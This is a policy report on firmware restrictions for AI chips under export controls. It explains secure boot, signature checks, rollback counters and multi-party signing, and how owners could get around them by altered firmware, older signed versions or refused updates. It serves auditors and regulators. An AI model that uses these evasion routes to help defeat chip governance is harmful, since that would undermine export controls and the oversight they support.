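# Old and Tampered Firmware as a Way Around Hardware Restrictions on AI Chips

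## How firmware restricts an AI chip, and what an isolated owner controls

Firmware is the low-level code that a chip loads when it starts and that governs how its hardware behaves. A chip's vendor, the company that designs it, can change this code without changing the silicon, which makes firmware an attractive place to put rules about who may use a powerful AI chip, how much, and where. Most such proposals grew out of the export controls the United States placed on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and the smuggling that followed. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed enforcing policy through the chips themselves, starting with firmware updates for exported chips and moving to stronger hardware later.

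The problem is that the owner, meaning the party that physically holds and operates the chips, decides when they start, which computer they are installed in and whether they ever connect to a network. Neither the vendor nor the regulator (the authority that sets the restriction or approves the chip's use) has anyone on site.

### Where firmware sits, and what it could restrict

An AI chip in a data centre works as an add-on to an ordinary server, called the host. The chip's circuits are the lowest layer, and nobody can change them after manufacture. Firmware runs just above them, on small control processors inside the chip. The next layer is the driver, a program on the host that hands work to the chip. The programs that train or run AI models run above the driver. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this arrangement for Nvidia's H100, a chip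 that many AI data centres use. It describes a Foundation Security Processor that starts the chain of checks, a GPU System Processor that initialises the chip and manages its resources, and a Secure Processor that handles encryption keys and appears to produce signed reports on the chip's state.

The owner administers the host and can replace any software on it, including the driver, so a restriction in the driver binds only owners who choose to keep that driver. A restriction in the circuits would bind every owner but requires a new chip. Firmware falls between the two because the vendor can revise it after sale and the chip can check it before running it.

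One of the three restrictions that come up most often is a usage limit, which counts the work a chip does and stops the chip at a ceiling. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes counting clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations, because every AI chip can already track them. Its example allows 10^15 cycles, or roughly a week at 1.5 billion cycles per second. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), measuring energy drawn or data moved to memory would also work, and a chip that kept several counts could compare them to catch tampering.

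A licence check makes the chip look for a signed permission before it computes. The permission can be an offline licence, a file that lets one chip do a set amount of work and needs no network connection. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent in which customers buy licences to unlock functions of a chip they already have.

To produce a location report, a server at a known place sends the chip a query and the chip signs a reply. Because signal speed is limited, the delay sets an upper bound on how far away the chip can be. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the precision at tens to hundreds of kilometres, enough to tell most countries apart. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The Chip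 Security Act, a bill that cleared a US House committee in March 2026, would require some form of location verification on exported chips.

Firmware could in theory enforce more ambitious rules. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest firmware that lets a chip connect only to an approved list of other chips, or that lets it run AI models but not train them. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, describes a certified firmware layer that limits the type and size of computations. Such rules are harder to implement because the firmware has to recognise what kind of work the chip is doing. Petrie chose a simple on-or-off limit partly to avoid that problem.

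Some chip tracking runs as software that the customer installs on the host, rather than in firmware. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to run one such tool, Fleet Intelligence, which verifies chips' identity and location and already covers more than 100,000 chips, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. The tool sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot by itself identify smuggled chips, according to reporting that Korea JoongAng Daily relayed in *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. It can help an honest operator prove which chips it has and where they are, but an owner who wants to avoid it can choose not to install it.

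### One start-up, step by step

Each stage of a modern start-up relies on digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that the vendor computes from a file with a secret key, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the file changes at all, the check fails. Firmware signing uses a digital signature to show that the vendor released exactly this version of the firmware. Secure boot is the start-up check that refuses firmware without a valid signature. Similarly, Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, accepts only legitimate firmware and operating systems (CNAS, 2024).

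The sequence below applies to Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and to the newer Blackwell generation. It draws on Gu and colleagues and on the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. Nvidia publishes little about the inner stages, so some of the detail is inferred by people outside Nvidia.

1. Power reaches the chip, and the Foundation Security Processor starts from boot code in read-only memory. That code checks the signature on the security processor's own firmware. Some boards carry a separate security controller that makes the same check from outside. None of the restrictions acts yet, though all of them depend on this step.
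2. The host loads the driver, which waits for the security processor to finish and then tells it where in the host's memory to find the next firmware, along with the signature. Nvidia usually ships this firmware in the same package as the driver.
3. The security processor verifies the signature and starts a first piece of firmware, which verifies and starts the main control firmware on the GPU System Processor.
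4. The control firmware takes charge. In Petrie's design the licence check comes here, after secure boot: without a valid, unused licence the chip reports an error and declines to compute. Limits on networking or on training would fit at the same point.
5. The driver passes a workload to the chip. From now on the usage limit acts, as the firmware subtracts clock cycles from the allowance and halts the chip at zero.
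6. A location report becomes possible only when the chip is installed and has a network connection, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot answer queries.

Step 2 matters to an auditor because the owner's computer supplies a file containing part of the firmware at every start. The protection therefore depends entirely on what the chip checks about that file, and a signature is only one of the things it could check.

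A running chip can also produce an attestation, a signed report that identifies the chip and the firmware it has loaded. The signing key derives from a secret that Nvidia fuses into each H100 during manufacture. An owner can withhold the report but cannot forge one without extracting that secret or finding a flaw in the chip.

The location report stops working in an isolated environment, a site where the chips have no outside network connection and outsiders cannot inspect them. Attestation still works inside the site, but nobody outside learns the result unless the owner chooses to share it. The licence check and the usage limit still work, since the chip performs both alone. An owner may cut the network in good faith. O'Gara and colleagues note that strong data-centre security may involve doing so, and Petrie's scheme lets owners of disconnected chips apply for licences by email.

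### Three routes around a restriction

An owner who wants to avoid a restriction in a vendor's firmware can try three approaches, which succeed or fail for different reasons.

The owner can remove the restriction from the firmware and try to load the altered file. Secure boot should reject the file because it no longer matches the vendor's signature. This protection depends on the signature check working correctly and the vendor's signing key staying secret.

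Even after the chip has taken the restricted firmware, the owner can instead load an older signed release from before the restriction existed. That release's signature is still valid, because a signature proves where a file came from, not whether the vendor still wants it used. Preventing this requires rollback protection, a check that refuses signed firmware older than a stored minimum version.

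The owner can also choose never to install the update, so the chip keeps running the firmware it had on the day of purchase. Rollback protection doesn't prevent this, because the chip receives a higher minimum version only when somebody installs the new firmware or raises the stored number in a separate step, and the owner does neither. Petrie proposes asking owners to raise the minimum when they first install the restricted firmware, then confirming through attestation that they did. At an isolated site, the request may go unanswered.

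| Route | What the chip runs | Vendor's signature | Check inside the chip that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the firmware | A changed copy without the restriction | Invalid | Secure boot |
| Returning to an older signed version | A genuine earlier release | Valid | Rollback protection |
| Never installing the update | The genuine release already on the chip | Valid | None, unless that release already carries an expiry |

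A chip maker can truthfully say that its chips run only firmware it has signed, even if an owner returns to an older signed version or ignores an update. An auditor who hears this learns something about altered firmware but nothing about the other two routes.

The routes also interact. Petrie observes that a signed release with a security flaw stays exploitable indefinitely on chips last updated before the fix. An owner who accepts the restricted firmware but refuses every later version keeps any flaws it has and gets unlimited time to look for them.

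### Chips already sold and chips still to be made

If a chip ships with the restriction, the vendor has already loaded the firmware and set the minimum version, so refusing updates gains the owner nothing at first. Adding the restriction to a chip the owner already has requires the owner's cooperation at least once, and the owner may not want to give it.

Sources differ on how many existing chips could have a restriction added, even with the owner's cooperation. Petrie is fairly optimistic. Nvidia's product description for the H100 lists signature checks and rollback protection, and he guesses that a firmware-only prototype would take three months and a sturdier version six, though he could not tell how much secure memory the chip has to spare for recording used licences. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more pessimistic. It says that location checks and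 offline licensing do not exist on current hardware, that they cannot be retrofitted without certain firmware already in place, and that this gap will last as long as the present stock of chips stays useful. The two positions are partly compatible, because Petrie's argument covers chips that have the necessary groundwork, while the later paper is concerned with the many types that may lack it. Nvidia likewise planned to offer its location tool on Blackwell chips first and was studying support for the older Hopper and Ampere generations, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

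CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of work to achieve adequate hardware security. Meanwhile, the stock of unrestricted chips grows, which is O'Gara and colleagues' main argument for acting quickly and for using methods that work on existing hardware. Future chips could also provide the most basic control without firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), for example, proposes a built-in off-switch.

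Unless the original firmware forces updates, however, a restriction built in at the factory covers only the rules that existed when the chip was made. The owner of a chip that ships in 2027 with that year's restriction can ignore a rule that the regulator writes in 2028, just as the owner of an old H100 can ignore the first rule.

### What three kinds of owner can do

How much this matters depends on who holds the chips. CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much an attacker is willing to spend and how much the attacker minds being discovered.

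In a minimally adversarial setting, owners spend little on evasion and are very averse to discovery. A commercial cloud company with a reputation and a supply contract to protect would probably fit this description. Such an owner is unlikely to tamper with firmware, because tampering would be hard to explain afterwards. Delaying an update or staying on an older version that happens to run better would be easier to explain, since both look like ordinary caution and sometimes are.

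In a covertly adversarial setting, owners will spend substantial resources but want to avoid getting caught. They can hire specialists, buy spare chips to experiment on and try all three routes. Deceiving an inspector is sometimes easier than tampering with the chip. A 2026 US indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that were already gone, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

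A covert owner is deterred from cheating when *p* × *C* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the loss from getting caught and *G* the expected gain. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this inequality from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. If the loss is twenty times the gain, any chance of detection above 5 percent is enough to deter cheating. Isolation lowers *p*, so with no network and no visits, a covert owner can do most of what an open one can, however much the owner wants to avoid exposure. But as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out, if a rule requires chips to report, a large number going silent would still alert the authorities. This works only if the regulator knows how many chips to expect.

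In an openly adversarial setting, such as when a government has seized chips or broken with an agreement, the owner will commit substantial resources and does not care who finds out. Such an owner can decline to provide attestation and has no reason to hide a broken seal. The only remaining obstacle is a restriction that stops the chip itself from working, and the owner is free to take the chip apart. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Nvidia's security model for the H100, as Gu and colleagues describe it, covers an attacker who controls the host, reloads firmware and moves chips between machines, but not one who opens the chip's package to probe the inside, which is difficult and quite likely to destroy the chip.

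The number of chips matters even for this owner, because training a leading AI model takes many thousands of them. Petrie argues that designers should worry most about attacks that work cheaply on thousands of chips at once. Delicate work on one chip at a time is hard to repeat at that scale, but the owner can refuse updates on any number of chips at no cost per chip.

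## Requiring the vendor's signature: what it blocks and what it lets through

A signature check can stop someone from loading altered firmware, but it can't close the other two routes around a restriction. Vendors already sign firmware for ordinary commercial reasons, so an auditor will usually find some form of check. How well it works depends on where the chip gets the vendor's public key and who can use the matching secret key.

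### How a chip checks a signature

To sign a finished firmware file, or image, the vendor first runs it through a hash function, a public procedure that reduces a file of any length to a fixed-length number called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one character of the image produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different image with the same SHA-256 hash. The vendor then combines the hash with its private key, a secret number, to make the signature, and ships the signature with the image.

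The chip does the rest at start-up. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, which documents an open-source security chip, describes a typical sequence:

1. The boot code finds the vendor's public key.
2. It computes the hash of the image it has received.
3. It applies the public key to the signature, which yields a value that depends on what the vendor signed.
4. It checks that value against the hash from step 2. If they agree, the chip may start the image. If they don't, it refuses.

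The arithmetic is simplest in RSA, an older signature scheme. The vendor publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. To sign a hash *h*, it computes *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *h*^*d* by *n*. The chip then computes *s*^*e* mod *n*, which gives *h* again because of how the vendor chose the three numbers. With toy values of *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a hash of 4 has the signature 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and the chip recovers 16^3 mod 33 = 4. If someone alters the image so that its hash becomes 5, the chip still recovers 4 from the signature and stops because the two values differ. Anyone could work out *d* from numbers this small, so real values of *n* are hundreds of digits long.

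Step 1 is easy to get wrong. An OpenTitan image carries a copy of the public key in its own header, which lets developers check a file on a laptop. If the chip trusted that copy, an attacker could alter the image, sign it with their own key, put the matching public key in the header, and pass the signature check. The chip therefore accepts only keys that also appear in its one-time-programmable memory, which nobody can rewrite. An auditor told that a chip "verifies signatures" should ask where the chip gets the key.

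### What a valid signature proves

Passing the signature check proves that someone with the private key signed this image and that nobody has changed it since. The check doesn't depend on the date. An image the vendor signed in 2023 still passes in 2027 because the file's hash and the chip's public key are the same. The vendor can stop distributing the old image, but that doesn't affect copies that owners have kept.

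Passing the signature check also doesn't prove that the image contains the restriction, because vendors make mistakes. In March 2021 Nvidia released a developer driver for its RTX 3060 graphics card, which was supposed to slow down when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The driver lacked part of the limit, and some owners could mine at full speed. Nvidia said it had included internal development code by accident and withdrew the driver, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. A signature check would not have caught this error in a driver or in firmware, because the file really did come from Nvidia. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) reported that Nvidia then made cards shipped from mid-May require a newer driver, but this did not cover cards that customers already had.

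A vendor's engineers will always need some firmware without the restriction, for testing. OpenTitan can limit the harm if such firmware leaks. When its boot code computes the hash, it can include values read from the chip's hardware, such as the device's identifier. An image signed for one laboratory chip then fails the signature check on every other chip.

The table compares four images that an owner might offer to a chip whose signature check works perfectly.

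| Image | Signature check | Does the chip run it? | Is the restriction in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy of the restricted firmware | Fails | No | The owner gets no working chip from this image |
| Old version, signed before the restriction existed | Passes | Yes | No |
| Current version | Passes | Yes | Yes, if the vendor included it correctly |
| Firmware signed with a stolen or misused key | Passes | Yes | Only if whoever used the key left it in |

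Blocking old firmware that the vendor signed requires rollback protection. An attacker with a stolen signing key could get past both the signature check and rollback protection by signing a tampered image and giving it a high version number.

The table omits owners who install nothing, because they never give the chip a new firmware image. On Nvidia's recent chips, the host supplies part of the firmware each time it loads, so installing nothing means keeping the old driver package.

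Whether voluntary updates are enough depends on what the regulator wants from the firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study of secure add-on hardware for AI chips, argues that they are enough if the hardware only has to report truthfully how the owner uses the chips, because the report also shows which set of rules it refers to. Voluntary updates are not enough if the owner has to comply with the new rules.

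### Nvidia's signed graphics firmware

The longest public record of how firmware signing works in practice on Nvidia's chips comes from Nouveau, a project that has been writing an open-source driver for Nvidia graphics cards since 2007, largely by reverse engineering. Signed firmware hindered its developers, who wanted full use of hardware that people had bought and were not trying to evade a regulator.

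On 26 September 2014, Nvidia employee Andy Ritger wrote to the project's mailing list about Falcon, the family of small control processors inside the company's graphics chips. In *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, Ritger (2014) explained that in the Maxwell generation, certain functions would be available only to Falcon firmware that Nvidia had signed. Few functions were restricted, but he expected the number to grow, and he suspected the decision would be unpopular.

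The developers' own accounts agree with this. In the conference slides *nouveau*, Airlie, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, dates the start of signed firmware to the second batch of Maxwell chips in 2014. Cards with those chips went on sale in September 2014, and Nvidia released signed firmware for them in February 2016, according to the Nouveau developers' *Status Report*. The open driver gained graphics acceleration a month later. Work on power management then stalled because it needed other signed firmware that Nvidia had not supplied.

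Without that piece the driver could not change the card's clock speed, which largely determines how fast the card works. The first Maxwell chips, released earlier in 2014, did not have the signing requirement. Nouveau's *Accelerated Open Source driver for NVIDIA GPUs*, the project's status page, lists manual clock control for those chips but gives "little hope" of it for the second batch and for most of the next two generations. Clock control returned with the Turing generation of 2018, once the open driver could use Nvidia's signed firmware for the GPU System Processor, so Nvidia decided when the function came back. Airlie notes that, in the meantime, the missing clock control made further work on the driver hard to justify.

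This is decent evidence that signing stops capable programmers from running their own firmware, but weaker evidence that it would stop a hostile owner with money. Airlie counts a single full-time developer on the project, and a public driver could hardly depend on a secret flaw or a stolen key. The developers also had no older version to use, because Nvidia had never given them signed firmware that did what they wanted. An owner of AI chips who wants to avoid a new restriction is better placed, because the firmware from before the restriction does everything the owner needs and already has a valid signature.

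The need for a matching driver may slow that owner down. Ritger wrote that Nvidia's engineers assume the firmware and the driver change together, and that they don't guarantee compatibility between versions. Going back to old firmware may therefore mean going back to the old driver too, and giving up any software that needs a newer one. An owner with a stable workload at an isolated site could probably accept that.

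### What the check depends on

If secure boot is optional, the owner can turn it off and skip the signature check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts this as tampering and suggests ways to make it leave a trace, such as secure storage or offline licensing. A trace is useful only if an inspector eventually looks for it. If a rule has to hold in an isolated environment, it is safer for the vendor to remove the option to turn secure boot off before the chip leaves the factory.

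Test and repair modes can have the same effect as an off-switch. OpenTitan divides a chip's life into states such as testing, development, production and return to the manufacturer, and a chip in the production state rejects anything signed with a test or development key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a specification for a security block inside data-centre chips, including graphics processors, says that certain states give an outside operator full access by design, for debugging or fault analysis. An auditor should find out who can put a shipped chip into such a state and whether the restriction still applies there.

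The signature requirement depends on sound boot code. The code that makes the first check is in read-only memory, so neither the owner nor the vendor can change it, and a flaw in it lasts as long as the chip. Flaws in firmware that loads later are easier to fix, provided the owner installs the fix.

The industry's record on secure boot is mixed. Baker and colleagues list Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia among the companies whose secure boot has failed in some product. They also describe a graduate student with a laptop who in 2020 broke an Intel security module with a high security certification, so certification does not prove that a product is secure. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing and secure start-up. Some products have improved. The publicly known ways around the iPhone's secure boot now work only on phones that have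 not been updated for several years, but an isolated owner's AI chips could easily be just as out of date.

Chips with flawed boot code would be very expensive to replace. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. It therefore makes sense to spend money on finding flaws before the chips ship. Baker and colleagues report that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and that Nvidia had no programme to reward people who report flaws. Petrie proposes such a programme for any firmware that enforces licences, with chip makers paying the rewards if the law allows it, so that they have a reason to get the design right.

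Even sound code can fail if someone interferes with the chip's electronics during the check, which is a matter for physical protection.

Signature checks depend on the vendor keeping its private key secret. Anyone who obtains the key can sign altered firmware, and every chip that trusts the key will accept it. Petrie points out that an employee could also defeat the check without stealing the key, by slipping a hidden weakness into an official release or getting the company's signing system to approve a modified version.

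Even when a regulator decides who may use the chips, the restriction depends on the vendor keeping its signing key secure. In Petrie's licensing scheme, the regulator signs licences with its own key, and the chip checks them against the regulator's public key. But that public key is part of the firmware, and only the vendor's signature protects it from being swapped. Anyone with the vendor's key could replace the regulator's public key with their own and then issue licences freely.

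If a vendor learns that its signing key has been stolen, it can revoke the key so that chips reject firmware signed with it. The H100's product description, which Petrie quotes, lists key revocation among the functions of the chip's boot security. The revocation instruction has to reach each chip, though, and an owner who keeps the chips isolated can block it as easily as an update. Revocation also disables every legitimate firmware image signed with the same key, so the vendor has to re-sign its current firmware with a new key.

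Misuse inside the company is harder to detect than a theft, because a secret signature leaves no mark on the official releases. A vendor can prove that it signed an image by producing the signature, but proving that it never signed another, such as an unrestricted version for a favoured customer, would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key, as Petrie and Aarne note. To produce such evidence, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that each party that approves updates keep its key inside a secure processor that adds a serial number to everything it signs and keeps a record. They have governments in mind, but a vendor could do the same, and an auditor could then look for gaps in the numbers. This would not reveal a copy of the key made before the key went into the processor.

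A firmware signature scheme has to stay secure for as long as the chip is in use. A large quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key in RSA and in the elliptic-curve schemes that have mostly replaced it. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and warned that the hardware supporting them may be impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure of a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the newer, quantum-resistant standards. Experts said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard.

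Some designs use two kinds of signature in case one is broken. OpenTitan combines an elliptic-curve signature with one that relies only on hash functions. The firmware format that CHIPS Alliance publishes for Caliptra has the manufacturer add a quantum-resistant signature to an elliptic-curve one. If the chip requires both signatures to be valid, an attacker has to break both.

### Who should hold the keys

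The vendor normally signs alone. This already works on existing chips, and it lets the company that best understands the firmware fix flaws quickly. But one theft or one disloyal employee is enough to defeat it, and the vendor's interests differ from the regulator's. Petrie expects chip makers to want a cheap mechanism that disturbs their customers as little as possible, and recommends that outsiders review the design.

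Signing protects an owner from firmware written by strangers, but not from the vendor or a government that can give the vendor orders. A hostile update from the vendor could slow the chips, disable them or give spies access, and it would pass the signature check. An owner who fears this has a legitimate reason to refuse updates.

Caliptra gives the owner some protection by requiring a second signature. The manufacturer's signature shows that the firmware is genuine, and the owner's ensures that the device takes only updates the owner has authorised. Neither party can install new firmware without the other. This prevents unannounced updates, but it also means the chip's own design lets the owner refuse any update. At an isolated site the owner can already refuse updates, so the regulator loses little there. It would lose more at sites where the vendor can currently update chips remotely.

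#### Vendor and regulator together

If the chip requires signatures from both the vendor and the regulator, a thief must steal keys from two organisations. The regulator can also examine each release before it runs, and might catch an error like the missing mining limit. Doing this properly requires staff who can read the firmware and work quickly, because urgent security fixes also have to wait for their review. If the regulator signs whatever the vendor sends, its signature protects against little more than theft of the vendor's key.

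Adding a second signer to chips already sold is awkward because their boot code contains only the keys and rules set at manufacture. If later firmware required a second signature, an owner could go back to a version that didn't, unless rollback protection prevented this. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer approval from the vendor to another party by revoking keys, which presumably requires the chip to have a place for the new party's key. It would be simpler to leave the chip unchanged and keep the vendor's single key in a signing device that works only when the vendor and the regulator both authorise it. The chip would still receive an ordinary vendor signature. This arrangement would not help if somebody had already copied the key.

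Shared signing does little for a foreign owner who distrusts the vendor's home government, because both signers answer to it.

#### Several states

That owner would find it more reassuring if rival states had to approve the same firmware. In the check Petrie and Aarne describe, the device computes the image's hash once and tests each signature against a list of authorised signers. It ignores signatures from anyone not on the list and repeated signatures from the same signer, and accepts the image when it has counted *k* valid signatures out of a possible *n*. As long as *k* is at least two, no signer can impose a restriction alone.

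The choice of *k* and *n* involves a tradeoff between protection against stolen or misused keys and the ability to sign updates when needed. Suppose that each key has a 5 percent chance of being stolen or misused during the chips' lifetime, and that each signer has a 10 percent chance of being unwilling or unable to sign a needed update. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the signers fail independently.

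| Who must sign | Chance that enough keys fall into the wrong hands | Chance that a needed update is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor alone | 5% | 10% |
| Vendor and regulator, both | 0.25% | 19% |
| Three states, all of them | 0.01% | 27% |
| Three states, any two | 0.7% | 3% |

Letting any two of three states sign is better on both counts than letting the vendor sign alone, but two states can then combine against the third. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one country. If signing takes *k* of *n* votes, a state can block such a rule alone only if it holds more than *n* − *k* of them, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on that many. That would come close to requiring all of those states to sign, which is slow and lets the state least worried about AI decide how strict the rules are.

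An update can also change the list of signers, or *k* itself. Petrie and Aarne consider this flexibility useful, and suggest requiring more signatures for an update that replaces the whole system than for one that adjusts a number within a set range. Changes to the list should surely be among the updates that need the most signatures, because otherwise a bare majority could use one vote to remove everyone else.

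A state also has to know what it is signing. Cryptographers have long suspected the NSA of planting subtle weaknesses in two US encryption standards, and Aarne and Petrie expect similar suspicions about any design that one side wrote alone. They recommend open-source designs, with the reasons for each choice open to every party's experts. Current AI chips run proprietary firmware, so a foreign government that added its signature today would mostly be relying on the vendor's account of what the firmware does.

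## Blocking older signed versions

Signature checks don't stop an owner from installing older firmware that the vendor signed before a restriction existed. Rollback protection is meant to prevent this. The chip stores a minimum-version counter, which can only increase, and refuses firmware with a lower version number.

How much rollback protection achieves depends on the counter's value. If nobody has raised the counter from zero, a chip with working rollback protection can still start the oldest firmware its vendor ever signed.

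### How the counter works

Nvidia's *Ratcheting* describes in detail the rollback protection for DRIVE, the company's line of chips for cars. The description may not match Nvidia's data-centre chips in every detail, but it shows which parts an auditor should ask about.

Each DRIVE firmware image carries a version number in the signed part of its header, so anyone who edits the number breaks the signature. The chip keeps its own number in fuses, tiny elements in the silicon that an electrical pulse changes permanently. At start-up the chip compares the image's version, *v*, with the counter, *c*:

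- If *v* < *c*, the chip abandons the start-up and either tries a spare copy of the firmware or enters a recovery mode.
- If *v* = *c*, the firmware starts.
- If *v* > *c*, the firmware starts, and Nvidia recommends raising the counter.

Fuses suit this job because nobody can reset them, but this makes counting harder. In ordinary binary, going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) means turning a bit back to 0, which a fuse can't do. Once DRIVE chips are in use, they therefore count blown fuses, so three blown fuses mean 3 and the next increase blows a fourth. The counter for Nvidia's MB1 start-up firmware has 32 of these fuses, which allows 32 increases after sale. A vendor that used one every month would run out in under three years. Nvidia can also set a starting value in separate fuses at the factory, and the chip adds it to the count.

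Other kinds of memory are riskier. Petrie warns that outsiders can usually write to standard flash memory easily. A cryptographic signature on the stored record stops someone from inventing a new value, but not from restoring an old one. Petrie is discussing the record of used licences, but a version counter has the same weakness. An auditor told that the counter is in "secure memory" should ask whether the owner could return that memory to an earlier state. Petrie would prefer to record used licences in fuses too. He guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of unused bits, so licences and version numbers could have to share limited space.

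Which code makes the comparison also matters. On DRIVE chips, the program that loads an image often checks the image's version before running it, and some images also check themselves. A self-check can't stop a release from running if the vendor wrote that release before adding the check. For the firmware on DRIVE's Falcon control processors, Nvidia describes a self-check and lists the loader's check as still to be determined.

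### Raising the counter after an update

Installing new firmware doesn't necessarily raise the counter. A chip with its counter at 5 and only version 3 installed will not start, so the safe sequence is to install the new version, confirm that it starts, and then raise the counter.

DRIVE chips keep two copies of their start-up firmware in case one fails, and raise the counter only to the older copy's version. If one copy is version 5 and the other is version 3, the counter stops at 3. This keeps the spare usable, but a chip running the latest firmware can still accept much older versions. An auditor should therefore check that the owner has updated both copies.

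The minimum version can also fail to increase for other reasons. On DRIVE, the company that builds the chip into its product has to blow a dedicated fuse to allow increases after sale. Even then, the chip skips the increase if its voltage or temperature is outside the safe range, and tries again at the next start-up. A data-centre chip with the same design could run for months between restarts and keep its old minimum until the next one.

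DRIVE chips tell the operating system whether an increase in the counter succeeded, failed or was skipped because nobody had opted in. A record that the owner installed version 5 doesn't show which of these happened, so Petrie wants the chip itself to confirm the counter's value, ideally through attestation. If a regulator is relying on the counter, the vendor should also make any opt-in choice before selling the chip, so that the owner can't decline.

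### An example with five versions

Suppose a vendor has signed five versions of its firmware. Versions 1 and 2 have no restriction, and version 3 introduces one. Version 4 keeps it but contains a flaw that lets the owner switch it off, and version 5 repairs the flaw. The table shows which versions a chip will start at each of four counter settings.

| Counter | Versions that start | Versions the chip refuses | How the owner could still avoid the restriction |
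|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | None | Run version 1 or 2, or use the flaw in version 4 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 | Use the flaw in version 4 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | Use the flaw in version 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No known way by changing versions |

Setting the counter to 3 is right when version 3 comes out. That setting becomes inadequate when version 4 comes out with a flaw, although the vendor may not discover the flaw until much later. Raising the counter to 4 does not help, because the chip then refuses version 3, which is sound, and still accepts version 4.

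Petrie's warning about flawed releases applies to a chip that the owner updated to version 3 and then left alone. Years later, once the flaw in version 4 is public, the owner can install version 4 and exploit the flaw. Rollback protection permits this because moving from 3 to 4 is an upgrade. Publishing version 5 doesn't help unless somebody also raises this chip's counter to 5.

A restriction holds only if every signed version with *v* ≥ *c* enforces it properly. That includes versions the vendor hasn't written yet, so a mistake in a future version 8 would also affect chips that are fully up to date today.

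Leaving the counter low gets riskier with each release. Suppose, for illustration, that each release has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that defeats the restriction, and that flaws in different releases are independent. A chip that accepts two releases then has about a 10 percent chance of accepting at least one flawed release, and a chip that accepts ten has about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95^10). Petrie recommends testing each version thoroughly before release and raising the counter whenever a new version repairs a vulnerability.

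### Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limit

A newer release can defeat a restriction, as happened in 2021 when Nvidia's own developer driver partly undid the mining limit on its RTX 3060. Nvidia had introduced the limit to keep the cards available to gamers. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced on Nvidia's blog that the card's drivers would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about 50 percent. Nvidia introduced a separate line of processors for professional miners at the same time.

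The RTX 3060 should have been an easy case because, as Ryan Smith pointed out in AnandTech, the card had no earlier driver without the limit. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, Nvidia had also said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS (its start-up firmware) protected the limit, and that going back to an older driver would not remove it.

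The faulty driver, 470.05, came out within three weeks of the card's launch. Bryan Del Rizzo, who ran public relations for Nvidia's GeForce cards, confirmed the mistake in a statement to TechRadar, reported in *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*. The driver had spread widely by the time Nvidia withdrew it. It also had no expiry date, so AnandTech expected that miners could use it indefinitely.

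The driver did less damage than it might have because it was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of Nvidia's other checks still worked. One of these checked the width of the card's connection to the computer, which is often narrow in mining machines. AnandTech estimated the profit from an unrestricted card at around $5 a day, enough to tempt hobbyists but far less than a developer of advanced AI might gain from unrestricted chips.

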